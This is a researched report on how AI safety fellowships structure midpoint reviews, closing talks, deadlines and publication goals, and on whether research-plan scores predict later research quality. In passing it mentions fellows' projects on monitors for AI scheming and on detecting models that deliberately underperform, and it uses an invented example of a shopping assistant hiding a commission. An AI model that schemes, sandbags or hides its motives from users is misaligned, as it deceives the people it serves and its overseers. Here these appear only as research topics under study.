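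Gersick's study offers only limited support for midpoint reviews in fellowships. Gersick did the analysis alone and designed the study to generate a theory rather than test one. Gersick also studied teams, whereas many fellows work alone, and designing a bank account is not much like research. The teams' own awareness of time seems to have prompted the change, so some fellows might reconsider their projects halfway through without a formal review.

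Later research supported Gersick's timing better than the explanation. Gersick had compared the midpoint to an alarm clock that suddenly makes a team aware of the time. *Watching the clock* (Waller, Zellmer-Bruhn and Giambatista, 2002) studied 38 groups, some with stable deadlines and others whose deadlines changed. The groups did change tasks at or near the midpoint, but their attention to time rose steadily as the deadline approached, which counts against the alarm clock idea. *Punctuated equilibrium and linear progression* (Chang, Bordia and Duck) analyzed 25 simulated project teams and found partial support for a combination of the two theories, in which teams abruptly change how they handle time and tasks while other aspects of the group develop gradually.

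Psych Safety's *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, a summary of Gersick's paper, adds that Seers and Woodruff (1997) attributed the midpoint pattern to people pacing themselves under a deadline rather than to how groups develop. That would make Gersick's finding more relevant to fellowships, since a fellow working alone has a deadline too. But a MATS fellow who expects an extension may have a later deadline in mind, and so may not feel in week five that half the time has gone.

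*Mood at the midpoint* reports a survey-based study of teams preparing for a military competition. The results largely supported the prediction that teams do best when they explore widely at first and less over the second half. Teams in a bad mood at the midpoint tended to keep exploring as the deadline approached. A reviewer who tells a fellow only that the project is failing could therefore prompt another month of searching, so it is probably wise for the two to agree on a smaller question before the meeting ends.

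## What is the closing presentation for?

After the midpoint, a fellow's next fixed deadline is usually the closing event. For the summer 2023 cohort at MATS, this was on Friday 1 September, the last day of the research phase. MATS allotted five minutes for each talk and five for questions, and cut speakers off at ten minutes. By default every fellow had to present, alone or with a team, but those who thought their findings might be dangerous to publicize could ask for other arrangements.

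MATS estimated that a talk would take 3 to 4 hours to prepare, about half the time it later suggested for a research plan. Fellows could present incomplete results, raise open questions and pick one project if they had worked on several.

The audience included mentors, staff, other fellows and outsiders who, as MATS put it, "might fund or hire you". The talk didn't count toward the extension, but MATS warned that staff from two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, might attend, and that a talk could help or hurt a funding application.

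### How the audience scored the talks

Audience members, including other fellows, graded each part of a talk from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("amazing"). Fellows who presented in person had to watch and grade at least two other talks.

| Part | Points | What a speaker needed for the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| What? | 50 | A thorough explanation of the project, clear findings tied to its goals, their significance and next steps |
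| Why? | 30 | A plausible threat model, a full theory of change, careful treatment of risks and open reasoning |
| Style | 20 | Useful visuals, confident delivery, compelling answers and time left for questions |

Only 30 of the presentation's 100 points depend on why the project matters, half as many as in the research plan. This makes sense because a fellow who has finished the program can no longer choose a better project, and the audience mostly wants to know what happened.

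The top grades are hard to reach in five minutes. At 150 words a minute, a speaker has about 750 words for the project, the findings, the threat model, the theory of change and the risks. MATS advised fellows to be clear rather than exhaustive, but a speaker who followed that advice might lose points for not being thorough.

None of the criteria directly covers whether the evidence supports the findings, the method was sound or the result is new. The closest is reasoning transparency, which is one of several things graders consider under "Why?". A speaker with a flawed experiment and excellent slides could score close to 100 unless somebody in the audience spotted the flaw, and five minutes of questions leaves little time for that. Fellows also get no points for describing approaches that didn't work.

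The rubric fits awkwardly with the permission to present incomplete results. Partial findings and clear negative ones are fine, but a speaker with no findings matches the description of the lowest grade. Delivery with moments of "digression, uncertainty, or irrelevance" matches a 3. An experienced speaker can admit serious doubts about the work and still sound confident, but a nervous newcomer may find it easier to leave them out.

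### What does 86 out of 100 tell anyone?

The typical talk in winter 2023-24 scored 86, which Rocket and colleagues call the median in their summary and the average later. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that the previous cohort's average was also 86.

If grades of 4 and 5 correspond to 80 and 100 points, the typical talk was better than "good", so the scores are not much use for telling fellows apart. If 86 is the median, half of the talks scored within the top 14 points of the scale.

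Some of the differences within that range must be noise. Winter talks received 15 ratings on average, but at least one received only 4. MATS hasn't published how much raters disagreed. If their scores for the same talk typically differed from its average by about 10 points, a talk with 4 ratings would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and one with 15 ratings a margin of about 5. Fellows who scored 90 and 86 could easily have given equally good talks.

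Raters also watched different talks, so a fellow could gain a few points by getting generous raters. Many of the raters were other fellows, who had worked beside the speaker for about two months and may have been reluctant to give a 2. Research plans, graded mostly by former fellows, scored at least ten points lower in the same two cohorts. Lenient raters at the talks would explain this gap, but so could the differences between the rubrics. The scores can still identify a talk that went badly, but MATS was probably right not to use them to decide who got an extension.

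### From talks for everyone to posters

In summer 2023, MATS held the talks in one day, in two rooms at once. The following winter it spread them over two days, partly so that nobody had to choose between talks, and devoted the whole first day to interpretability.

By August 2025, most fellows no longer gave a talk. All 98 took part in a poster session, and MATS also invited ten teams to give "spotlight talks" (MATS, 2025). MATS doesn't explain the change, but the cohort's size would have been reason enough, since 98 separate ten-minute talks would last more than 16 hours.

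A poster suits some purposes better than a talk. The fellow can speak for a minute to one visitor and for twenty to another, depending on what each wants to know, and a visitor with a serious objection doesn't have to fit it into a five-minute question period. But a fellow may get no useful visitors, and most fellows miss the chance to practice speaking to a full room, since the ten spotlight talks in 2025 had only 15 listed speakers.

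MATS (2026) used the same format on 28 March 2026 for its winter cohort of 87 fellows. The fellows produced 54 posters, which means many of them shared one. MATS selected eight spotlight talks, but the speakers for one couldn't present and had only their poster to show.

This appears to be the latest symposium MATS has written about publicly, but MATS has probably held at least one since. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort that ran from June through August, and MATS (2026) scheduled the autumn program to end on 4 December.

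Fellows who miss a spotlight slot may get another chance to give a talk. MATS has also held an evening of research talks in London for past and present fellows. One talk, on the "unplanned handover" of control to AI systems, seems to come from a project that appeared only as a poster in August 2025.

### Choosing speakers before the results exist

In both 2025 and 2026, MATS chose spotlight speakers based on their mid-program research plans. About half of the research was still to come, so the organizers did not yet know how the projects would turn out.

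Choosing speakers before the last week removes one bad incentive. If MATS waited until then, a fellow with a negative result would have a reason to try one analysis after another until something looked exciting. A fellow who already has a slot can report the negative result and still give the talk, assuming MATS doesn't withdraw the invitation.

Fellows compete on their plans instead. A plan with an alarming threat model and a confident schedule may look like a better basis for a talk than one that frankly lists its doubts. The plan already counted toward the extension in summer 2025, so the spotlight talks gave fellows a second reason to oversell it. But getting fellows to take the plan seriously had been a problem in 2023, and the talks gave those who didn't want an extension some reason to do so. The ten talks in 2025 covered all six research tracks, so the organizers may have wanted variety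 as much as the best plans.

Selecting speakers could also make it harder for them to drop a failing project. If the main experiment fails in week six, a fellow without a slot can quietly switch to a different question. A chosen speaker has to tell the organizers that they can't give the planned talk, and may prefer to spend another three weeks trying to rescue the project.

Strong results can still attract attention when speakers are chosen early. In its account of the March symposium, MATS singles out two projects that weren't among the spotlight talks. One is an AI agent that reached the world's top 40 in hacking competitions. The other, which MATS calls a "standout result", is a tool that generates tests for AI scheming 100 times faster than manual methods. Fellows who want to be noticed therefore still have good reason to finish with a striking number.

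### SPAR's Demo Day and the PIBBSS symposium

SPAR's event is much more openly about careers. SPAR (2025) expected more than 40 projects at its Demo Day in May 2025, and the December event had more than 90. The December event took place in Gather Town, an online space where visitors move between posters and talk to whoever is nearby. SPAR scheduled 90 minutes of posters, an hour of short talks, a career fair with the first half hour reserved for participants, and prizes at the end. The organizations at the fair included METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

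A visitor who spent five minutes at each poster could see 18 of them, a fifth of the total. Most fellows were competing for a short visit, so a clear title and a surprising chart probably helped. The prizes may add to the competition, since SPAR lists cash prizes alongside publications and jobs among past participants' achievements. It is unclear how the judges weigh a finished result against a promising but incomplete one.

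Demo Day may be more useful to a SPAR fellow than a symposium is to a MATS fellow. A MATS fellow in Berkeley can meet researchers at lunch, whereas a SPAR fellow may have worked from home for three months and met only their mentor and a few teammates. One commenter on the May announcement praised the event for reaching people who live far from the main research centers and can't afford to travel there.

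PIBBSS added a symposium in 2023, the same year as its three reports. About 170 people attended at least part of it, for a cohort of 18 fellows. Nora and Dusan thought it made a natural end to the program, spread the fellows' ideas to other researchers and tended to help fellows with their next steps. These benefits are plausible, but the attendance figure shows only that people were interested. Nora and Dusan don't say how many fellows found a collaborator, a job or useful criticism through the event.

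### Which purposes need finished results?

A closing presentation gives fellows a date to work toward, practice explaining their work, feedback, and access to people who can offer jobs or funding. Only the last of these clearly benefits from finished results.

The presentation date works as a deadline only if fellows need something to show, but a partial result and an honest account of what is missing are enough. Fellows can practice presenting without any results of their own. In winter 2023-24, MATS ran a "PowerPoint Karaoke" session in which fellows presented somebody else's slides. It also held weekly sessions of short, informal talks, where a fellow could find out early, for example in week three, that others didn't understand the research question.

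Feedback is usually more useful before the results are final, so the last day of a program is a poor time for it. In summer 2023, MATS promised fellows their evaluations by 8 September, a week after the talks. The 25 fellows who joined the extension phase, which started on 18 September, could act on the comments then. The other 35 had to find their own time to do so. The format of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, a showcase for projects from a short training program, would also work earlier in a fellowship. Presenters give a two- or three-minute overview, and visitors then join small groups to discuss the projects that interest them.

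Employers and funders who know a fellow only from five minutes at a poster can judge a completed experiment more easily than a half-formed idea, however good the idea is. At the end of both 2023 MATS programs, fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle more often than anything else (75% in summer and over 60% in winter). A talk about unfinished work doesn't remove that obstacle, though it may lead to a conversation with someone who can help finish it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the published ratings of networking events by MATS's winter fellows leave out the symposium.

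### Early criticism or a tidy story?

The main argument for showing unfinished work is that someone in the audience may know something the fellow doesn't. In the invented study of shopping assistants, a listener might point out that companies often train models to keep their instructions confidential, so a model that denies knowing about the commission might be following that training rather than hiding its motives. By the closing talk, the fellow has no time to run a new experiment but can still avoid publishing the wrong conclusion.

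The fellow gets this kind of help only by describing what actually happened, which is harder in a short talk. Suppose the pilot produced too few switches, so the fellow instead tested whether the model hides an order to favor the worse product. The fellow could easily present this fallback as the original plan. The audience would then not hear that the model had mostly ignored the commission, which some of them might find more interesting than the main result. Mentioning it would take about ten seconds, but the fellow would earn no points for it under the 2023 rubric.

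The short abstracts from August 2025 suggest that fellows often admit the limits of their work. Adam Karvonen reported some evidence that models could learn to introspect in a narrow setting, "but no generalization". Krishna Patel had confined a model's French to particular parts of the network and still planned to try the method on more realistic cases.

Several of the teams chosen for spotlight talks also wrote a separate poster abstract for what appears to be the same work, and at least two were more candid in the poster abstract. Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper mention only there that they changed direction after testing their first monitors for AI scheming. Benjamin Arnav and Yulong Lin, who studied how to detect models that deliberately underperform, write in their poster abstract that inconsistencies distinguish such models from merely incompetent ones "in some cases". They left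 that qualification out of the talk abstract. This is weak evidence, since most of the other pairs show no such difference, these two talk abstracts are shorter than the poster versions, and the speakers may have explained everything in their talks. Still, MATS could easily guard against such omissions. It already has every speaker's research plan, so it could ask them to open with the goal they wrote down at the midpoint and say what has changed since.

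## Do deadlines and required papers get more projects finished?

A fellow can finish a project in at least four senses. They can hand something in to the program, post it where anyone can read it, get a workshop or conference to accept it, or answer the question they set out to study. Programs usually advertise one or two of these, and different programs seldom advertise the same ones.

A project can achieve some of the four without the others. In the invented study of shopping assistants, the hidden commission might change the model's advice in only 3 of the 40 pilot requests. A fellow who writes a two-page report on this for the program has handed something in and answered a question, by finding that this incentive rarely changes this model's advice. But nobody outside the program can read the report, and few conferences would want two pages on a small pilot. Another fellow might get a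 paper on the fallback experiment accepted but never learn whether a model would favor the worse product without being told to.

Projects are easiest to count as finished when fellows hand something in, but nearly everyone will do that wherever a program requires it. Outsiders can check work that fellows post publicly, although a hasty blog post counts as much as a careful paper. Counting only accepted papers brings in reviewers who don't work for the program, but they take months and reject some sound papers. A project could also count as finished when it answers its research question, which is presumably the purpose of a research fellowship. This is the hardest to measure because somebody has to read the work and decide whether it does.

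### LASR Labs: twelve weeks to a submitted paper

LASR Labs has the strictest requirement of the programs compared earlier. After the week of judging candidate projects, staff match participants into teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor. Each team then has twelve weeks to write and submit a paper. A preprint posted online is enough, so the paper doesn't have to pass peer review.

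Staff and teammates, as well as the deadline, help keep a LASR Labs team working. Staff run workshops on writing, engineering and research, and help participants stay productive. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs recommended the program to people who like working in a team "with an emphasis on group accountability". Each participant has two or three teammates who need their code, so a lost week is more likely to be noticed than if they were working alone.

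The publication results look good, though the numbers are small. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, a recruitment message, reports that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted by NeurIPS workshops or by ICLR. Both are leading machine learning conferences. For the spring 2025 cohort, Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, reports a 50% acceptance rate at NeurIPS, with one paper chosen for an oral presentation.

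Neither message includes the number of papers behind the 50% rate, but LASR Labs also mentions three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them with an oral presentation. If these are the spring cohort's papers, the cohort wrote six, and one more or one fewer acceptance would have changed the rate to 67% or 33%. The 2023 figure of four in five includes workshops, which are generally easier to get into, so the drop to one in two doesn't suggest that the program got worse.

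The 2023 figure is more useful for judging the deadline because it counts groups, so any group that never finished would have lowered it. The 2025 figure might leave out teams that gave up, since it counts papers.

Work done after the program may also contribute to a paper's acceptance. The next LASR Labs cohort finishes on 9 April 2027. In 2024, the NeurIPS paper deadline was 22 May. If the 2027 deadline falls at about the same time, a team could post its preprint in April to meet the program's requirement, then spend another six weeks improving the paper before submitting it.

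### From 80% to 65% at Anthropic

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it planned a six-month, full-time pilot for 10 to 15 people and wanted each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. By the time it recruited for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it had cut the fellowship to four months and relaxed the goal to "a public output", such as a paper submission.

Anthropic told those applicants that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. Its more recent figure is lower, at over 65% of more than 200 fellows. The lower figure may not mean that fellows finished less once the program stopped aiming for a paper from each of them.

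The lower figure could be entirely due to timing. If exactly 65% of 200 fellows have published, that is 130 people. If 40 of the 200 joined too recently to have published anything, then 130 of the other 160 have published, which is 81%, and the rate hasn't changed. If only 10 joined too recently, the rate is 130 out of 190, or 68%, and has probably fallen.

Forty is a plausible guess. Anthropic probably published its figure while the July 2026 cohort was still at work, because applications for January closed on 18 October and a four-month cohort that started in July would finish in November. It's hard to be more precise because Anthropic doesn't give the size of each cohort and some fellows may publish before they leave.

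The two figures also measure different things. A manuscript that still needs a month of polishing might count as a paper a fellow has "produced" but not as "published" work. But published work could include software or a blog post, which would raise the newer figure.

The rate may also have really fallen, but the softer goal would be only one of several explanations. Six months at 40 hours a week is about 1,040 hours, and four months is about 690. The program has also grown well beyond its pilot, and mentors may have less time for each fellow.

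### What fellows finish after the program ends

At MATS, many fellows do most of their publishable work in the extension phase. Fifty fellows applied for the April to July 2024 extension, and MATS accepted 36. Many of them said the extension was often the only part of the program in which they produced legible work.

About 75% of MATS fellows published a paper, blog post or code from their fellowship work. The share who got work through peer review is less clear. MATS reports 57%, but describes this in one place as a share of all fellows and in another as a share of those who published, which would make it 43% of all fellows.

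Only 18 of the 36 fellows took part in the follow-up about five months later, and the 75% seems to come from them. The true rate could be anywhere from about 38%, if none of the others had published anything, to about 88%, if all of them had. Fellows with a paper to report may have been more willing to reply.

MATS set almost no deadlines during these four months, but conference deadlines became the fellows' milestones and influenced what they worked on. NeurIPS papers were due on 22 May, about seven weeks in, and papers for an interpretability workshop at ICML, another machine learning conference, were due a week later. A conference deadline is in some ways better than one a program sets for itself, because nobody can negotiate an extra week and the reviewers have no stake in the program's success. Fellows who miss it can also usually submit to another conference within a few months.

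Fellows liked the freedom of the extension after working to a fixed schedule, but some also asked for soft deadlines. MATS considered adding milestones that matched the conference calendar.

The main program had a closing date, yet fellows reached the end of it without publishable results. The 36 who continued then had about 16 more weeks with little structure, and most of those who replied had published by the end of the year. This suggests that the extra time did more for publication than the deadline did. The comparison is imperfect, though, because fellows did their reading and learned their tools in the first ten weeks, and they had to prepare a talk for the closing event rather than a paper. The 36 were also the fellows whose mentors and funders thought the work worth continuing.

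One Pivotal fellow's experience shows that a deadline can help someone finish a paper but leave less time for job applications. The fellow, who has a legal background and studied liability for AI companies, spent the first three weeks narrowing the question, the next three on drafts, and the last three in a "sprint" to finish the paper. Most of the other fellows finished theirs after the program. Looking back, the fellow wished they had known that they didn't have to finish in nine weeks, and regretted not applying for more jobs and other opportunities during the sprint.

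The table shows how little the published rates have in common.

| Program and round | What counted as finished | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, 2023 | Accepted by a workshop or conference | 80% | 5 groups |
| LASR Labs, spring 2025 | Accepted by NeurIPS | 50% | Papers, probably 6 |
| Anthropic, cohorts before the January 2026 application deadline | Produced a paper | Over 80% | Fellows, number not stated |
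| Anthropic, all cohorts since early 2025 | Published work | Over 65% | More than 200 fellows |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | Published a paper, post or code | About 75% | Apparently 18 of 36 fellows |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | Passed peer review | 43% or 57% | Apparently 18 of 36 fellows |

The LASR Labs rates are for teams or their papers, while the others are for individuals. If four people share a successful paper, it counts as one success in a team rate but four in an individual rate. None of the rates measures how many research questions the fellows answered.

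### Projects that don't fit the count

AI Safety Camp describes the results of its January to April 2025 round project by project, which gives more detail than a single percentage would. One four-person team studied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, as a way to detect deception. An early deadline led the team to submit a workshop paper in mid-February, about six weeks after starting, and it spent the next two months on further experiments.

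Other teams had less to submit but had still learned something. One built toy worlds with randomly generated scientific laws and found that leading language models could discover the laws, though not reliably. Another investigated what is left out by sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into more understandable parts. Some of its experiments were inconclusive and it got stuck training a further tool, so it wrote a proposal for how someone else could continue. A team of 23 studied models that predict sequences of numbers, reported preliminary results and planned to carry on.

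The stuck investigation and the preliminary one would both count as failures if judged by conference acceptance. But a clear account of where an experiment stopped working could save the next team weeks of work, which is more than some accepted papers do. A publication rate would also be no use for judging the work of one group that made videos and handed out flyers about AI risk in San Francisco, where it talked to thousands of people.

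The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, a seven-week program held during Australia's Omicron wave, is a more extreme case. Its organizers wanted each participant to have a project, but only one participant had a research project. The others spent the time working out what to do next. Two had just finished honors degrees and were about to start doctorates, and two were thinking of changing careers.

This isn't evidence that fellows do research only when someone demands a paper. The organizers mostly advertised other kinds of work because they couldn't guarantee anyone a mentor. They also considered it silly to distract people from preparing for a doctorate with a seven-week research project, and thought the greatest benefit was getting two newcomers started in the field.

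Even so, the lead organizer wanted more structure the next time. Fellows reflecting on their careers would write a set of key questions at the start, post an update in the middle and finish with a short document. This was meant to let organizers and other fellows follow their progress and offer help. Such deliverables could serve that purpose even if they didn't lead to more papers.

### A famous experiment that no longer counts

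None of these programs has compared similar fellows with and without a deadline, so experiments in other settings offer the best chance of isolating a deadline's effect. For more than twenty years, the best-known study was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. It seemed to show that people do better when someone else sets them evenly spaced deadlines. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

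The two main studies in Ariely and Wertenbroch's paper resemble a fellowship's choice between milestones and a single closing date. In one, 99 professionals on a course wrote three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines and the other chose its own. In the other study, 60 students proofread three texts over 21 days. Some had a text due every week, some chose their own deadlines, and some had everything due on the last day. The reported average was 136.1 corrections for students with weekly deadlines and 71.1 for those with only a final deadline.

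Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the proofreading data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* and concluded that somebody had tampered with the data or invented them. The gap between those two groups was 2.5 standard deviations, which is larger than the difference in height between men and women. Of the 20 students in the last-day group, 18 had exactly the same number of corrections as another student on each of the three texts.

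*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) reports that, in the course data, 13 of the 49 final grades in the section that chose its own deadlines didn't match the formula behind all the others. Without those departures from the formula, students who spread out their own deadlines no longer did as well as students whose deadlines the instructor had spaced. The section with imposed deadlines still had the higher average, but the two sections could have differed for other reasons.

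Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that the surviving records weren't enough to explain them. Neither study can now support any claim about fellowships.

### What happened when others ran the experiment?

Before the retraction, two economists had repeated the proofreading study in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025). They gave 124 participants three texts, each with 100 errors, and three weeks to correct them. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. The economists randomly assigned participants to weekly deadlines, deadlines of their own choosing or a single final deadline.

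The deadlines made almost no difference to the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. People with weekly deadlines handed in 52% of the texts, slightly more than the other groups. But in an earlier run with 120 people, described in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2024), the group with weekly deadlines handed in the fewest, so the difference is probably noise.

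The 2024 draft also gives the F-statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. An F-statistic should be around 1 if the deadlines do nothing, and in this experiment it had to exceed about 3 to be statistically significant. For errors found, it was 19.1 in the original data and 0.2 in the new run.

Many people also dropped out, which the original study didn't report. In the 2024 run, 51 of the 120 never handed in the first text, including 19 who never logged in after the opening session. Only 54 handed in all three texts.

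In their replication, Hyndman and Bisin didn't have the original instructions, doubled the payments, and moved the work online. These differences applied to all three groups, so it's hard to see why they would hide a large benefit of weekly deadlines.

The same two economists had found somewhat worse results for deadlines in a different experiment. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 meaningless "words". In the main version, 197 students had two weeks to complete three lists for $15 per list. A student who missed a deadline could no longer earn the money for that list.

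| Deadlines before the final date | Lists completed |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Evenly spaced, set by the experimenters | 40.6% |
| Chosen by the student | 36.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). The gap between no deadlines and imposed ones is smaller and could more easily be due to chance. In another version, students had one week to complete a single list for $20. Of those who could set themselves a deadline, 57.1% finished, compared with 45.6% of those who couldn't, but this difference wasn't significant.

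Students with deadlines started slightly earlier than the others, but much closer to their due date. This mattered because the lists were harder than students expected. On average, students thought they had at least an 83% chance of completing everything, but no group completed more than about 57% of its lists. Those who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50% chance of completing the list, compared with 70% or more for those who started at least a week ahead. This may be partly because better organized people start sooner.

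Bisin and Hyndman also tried to estimate how much of the failure was due to procrastination. In their model, someone deciding whether to work today multiplies any later reward by a number, β, which is 1 for a person who doesn't favor the present. For the students in the one-list version who seemed prone to procrastinate, the first estimate was 0.23, so a $20 payment would feel like about $4.60 when the work was due to begin. The estimate rose to between 0.6 and 0.7 when Bisin and Hyndman counted attempts instead of completed lists, because many students who looked like procrastinators had tried and failed. In the three-list version, the estimate was 1, so there was no sign of this kind of procrastination.

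A deadline can get a procrastinator to start, but it doesn't help someone who has underestimated the work. If a fellow's main problem is that experiments take twice as long as expected, setting an earlier due date may only make the project fail sooner.

A third experiment had a similar result. Hyndman and Bisin describe a study by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) in which students could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, compared with about 40% when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Weekly minimums give students more ways to fail, and a busy student may do better by studying for 5 hours one week and 20 the next.

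People seem to want deadlines anyway. In the 2025 replication, about nine in ten participants who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, despite the fines for lateness. Wertenbroch distinguishes the finding that people want deadlines, which other research supports, from the claim that deadlines improve performance, which has lost its main evidence. The MATS fellows who asked for soft deadlines might therefore have wanted something that would not help them finish.

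### How much of this applies to fellows?

Everyone in the two experiments by Hyndman and Bisin had a final deadline, but whether they also had earlier deadlines varied. The results are therefore more relevant to plans and midpoint reports than to a required paper. They don't show what would happen if LASR Labs told its teams to submit whenever they were ready.

The students also had much less at stake. One who abandoned a list of nonsense words lost $15, and nobody they knew found out, whereas a fellow who abandons a paper may disappoint a mentor, lose a chance at funding and have to explain the gap to an employer. With that much pressure already, an extra deadline might add little. But it might also help fellows more than it helped the students, because mentors and research managers can respond to an early draft, while the experimenters only collected the work.

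Most fellowship milestones are less strict than the deadlines for the word lists, since a fellow who hands in a research plan two days late can still finish the project. The proofreading experiment, with its daily fines, is therefore a closer comparison, and it found no clear harm or benefit. The risk of starting too late probably still applies to fellowships, because a team that begins writing in week 11 could discover in week 12 that its main result depends on a bug.

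### Selection and ready-made projects

Even if every program published the same kind of completion rate, it would be hard to tell how much deadlines contributed to it. LASR Labs chooses participants through a skills assessment and an interview. Anthropic uses reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. It looks for people who can "implement ideas quickly". People selected in these ways would probably finish more projects than average under almost any rules.

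Fellows also start with projects that more experienced researchers have already thought about. A good mentor knows roughly what fits into four months and is unlikely to suggest an experiment that needs data nobody has. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing. A fellow who has to find a question, a mentor and a budget alone could easily lose a month before running any experiments.

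Anthropic has no stated rule that fellows must submit a paper, yet over 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers. This suggests that a program can reach a high rate without strict requirements, at least with strong applicants, close mentoring and generous funding. The requirement at LASR Labs may still help, since its participants might finish less without it, and a team that has to agree on a paper may need a firm deadline more than one person does.

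Comparisons within a program have the same problem. PIBBSS introduced its reports as its fellows became more experienced. Dovetail had no papers after its first three months, but it works in a field where results tend to come slowly.

An experiment at LASR Labs could test whether the deadline itself gets more projects finished. The staff could choose participants and projects as usual, then randomly assign half of the teams to submit by week 13 and the other half to submit at any time within a year. Independent readers would later assess what each team had published and whether it had answered its research question. But if 80% finished under one rule and 60% under the other, the experiment would need about 80 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take 27 cohorts at six teams per cohort.

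## Do scores on research plans show which fellows do good research?

MATS uses plan scores to help decide who gets an extension, so it presumably expects fellows with better plans to do better research. An analysis of MATS data from May 2026 tested this by comparing plan scores with mentors' ratings and later publications. It covers the winter 2024-25 (MATS 7.0), summer 2025 (8.0) and winter 2026 (9.0) cohorts.

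The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own website. If it is genuine, it is one of 31 analyses that MATS produced to improve how it selects fellows (MATS, 2026). Some of its details match public information. MATS says it had 87 fellows in winter 2026, the same number as in the publication data, and Kidd uses the same new full name for the organization, Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. An outsider could have copied those details but would have had trouble getting mentors' ratings. The figures are probably real, but they are unconfirmed because MATS doesn't appear to have published the correlations anywhere else.

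The analysis expands the winter 2026 plan's initials as "Final Research Plan", but MATS calls it the Fellow Research Plan, so "Final" is probably a mistake rather than a sign that fellows wrote an earlier version.

### A weak link at best

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree. It ranges from 1, if the orderings are identical, to -1, if one is the reverse of the other, and is about 0 if they are unrelated.

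The mentor rating in the table is the average of four ratings: skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The 95% intervals are approximate and don't come from the analysis, which gives none for these figures.

| Cohort | Plan score and mentor rating | 95% interval | Plan score and having published | Plan score and number of publications |
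|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 (76 fellows) | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | -0.09 to 0.30 | -0.03 (100 fellows) | -0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | -0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 (87 fellows) | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.23 is small. If you picked two fellows at random from cohort 7.0, the one with the better plan score would also have the better mentor rating about 58% of the time. In cohort 9.0 it would be about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

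The table gives no good reason to think that fellows with better plans published more. The analysis describes the correlations with publication as "generally positive", and four of the six are above zero. But the largest is 0.08, and with cohorts of this size each could be off by about 0.2 in either direction.

### Is the link getting weaker?

The analysis also includes the claim that the correlation with mentor ratings is decreasing across cohorts. The three figures do fall, but their intervals overlap a great deal. If the true correlation had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between cohorts 7.0 and 9.0 about 28% of the time. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.25.

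Even these intervals are probably too narrow. MATS has let teams submit a joint plan, so some of the 98 fellows may share a score, which would leave fewer than 98 independent comparisons.

The measures also changed. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average plan scores of 78.3, 79.8 and then 2.8, so the last cohort's reviewers must have used a very different scale. Rank correlation isn't affected by the change of scale, but reviewers who look for different things will rank fellows differently. The mentor rating changed slightly too. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the first two cohorts already had an overall rating, but the analyst had to average the four parts to make one for 9.0. Either change could explain a lower correlation in 9.0.

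The tables on this site are more trustworthy than the commentary, which contradicts them in other places too. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says that information from applications explains less than 25% of the variation in mentor ratings, but its table shows 34% for one cohort and 26% for another. MATS also says that former fellows in a survey credited the program with improving their skills less often than with giving them connections or a stronger résumé, but skills received the most mentions, with 32.

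### Why might the scores predict so little?

Plan scores may measure something mentors don't rate. Most of the 2024 rubric's points depended on why a project matters, so a fellow could score well and then run the experiments badly. According to the analysis, the winter 2026 rubric may measure how much a project reduces AI risk, while mentors judge how well fellows carry out research. The analysis uses only the plan's total score, but MATS could check this explanation by comparing scores for each section of the plan with each of the four mentor ratings.

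The scores may also be noisy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, with four researchers reading each one. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, others agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and the one whose preference was being checked felt strongly confident.

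Some of the disagreements were substantive. In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

MATS's reviewers may do better than this. An AI model wrote the proposals in the experiment, and the researchers had only about six minutes for each before the discussion. Many of the proposals may also have been about equally good. When a confident researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points out of five, others agreed 83% of the time, though this figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs. So scores might identify an unusually weak plan even if they can't rank the plans in the middle of a cohort.

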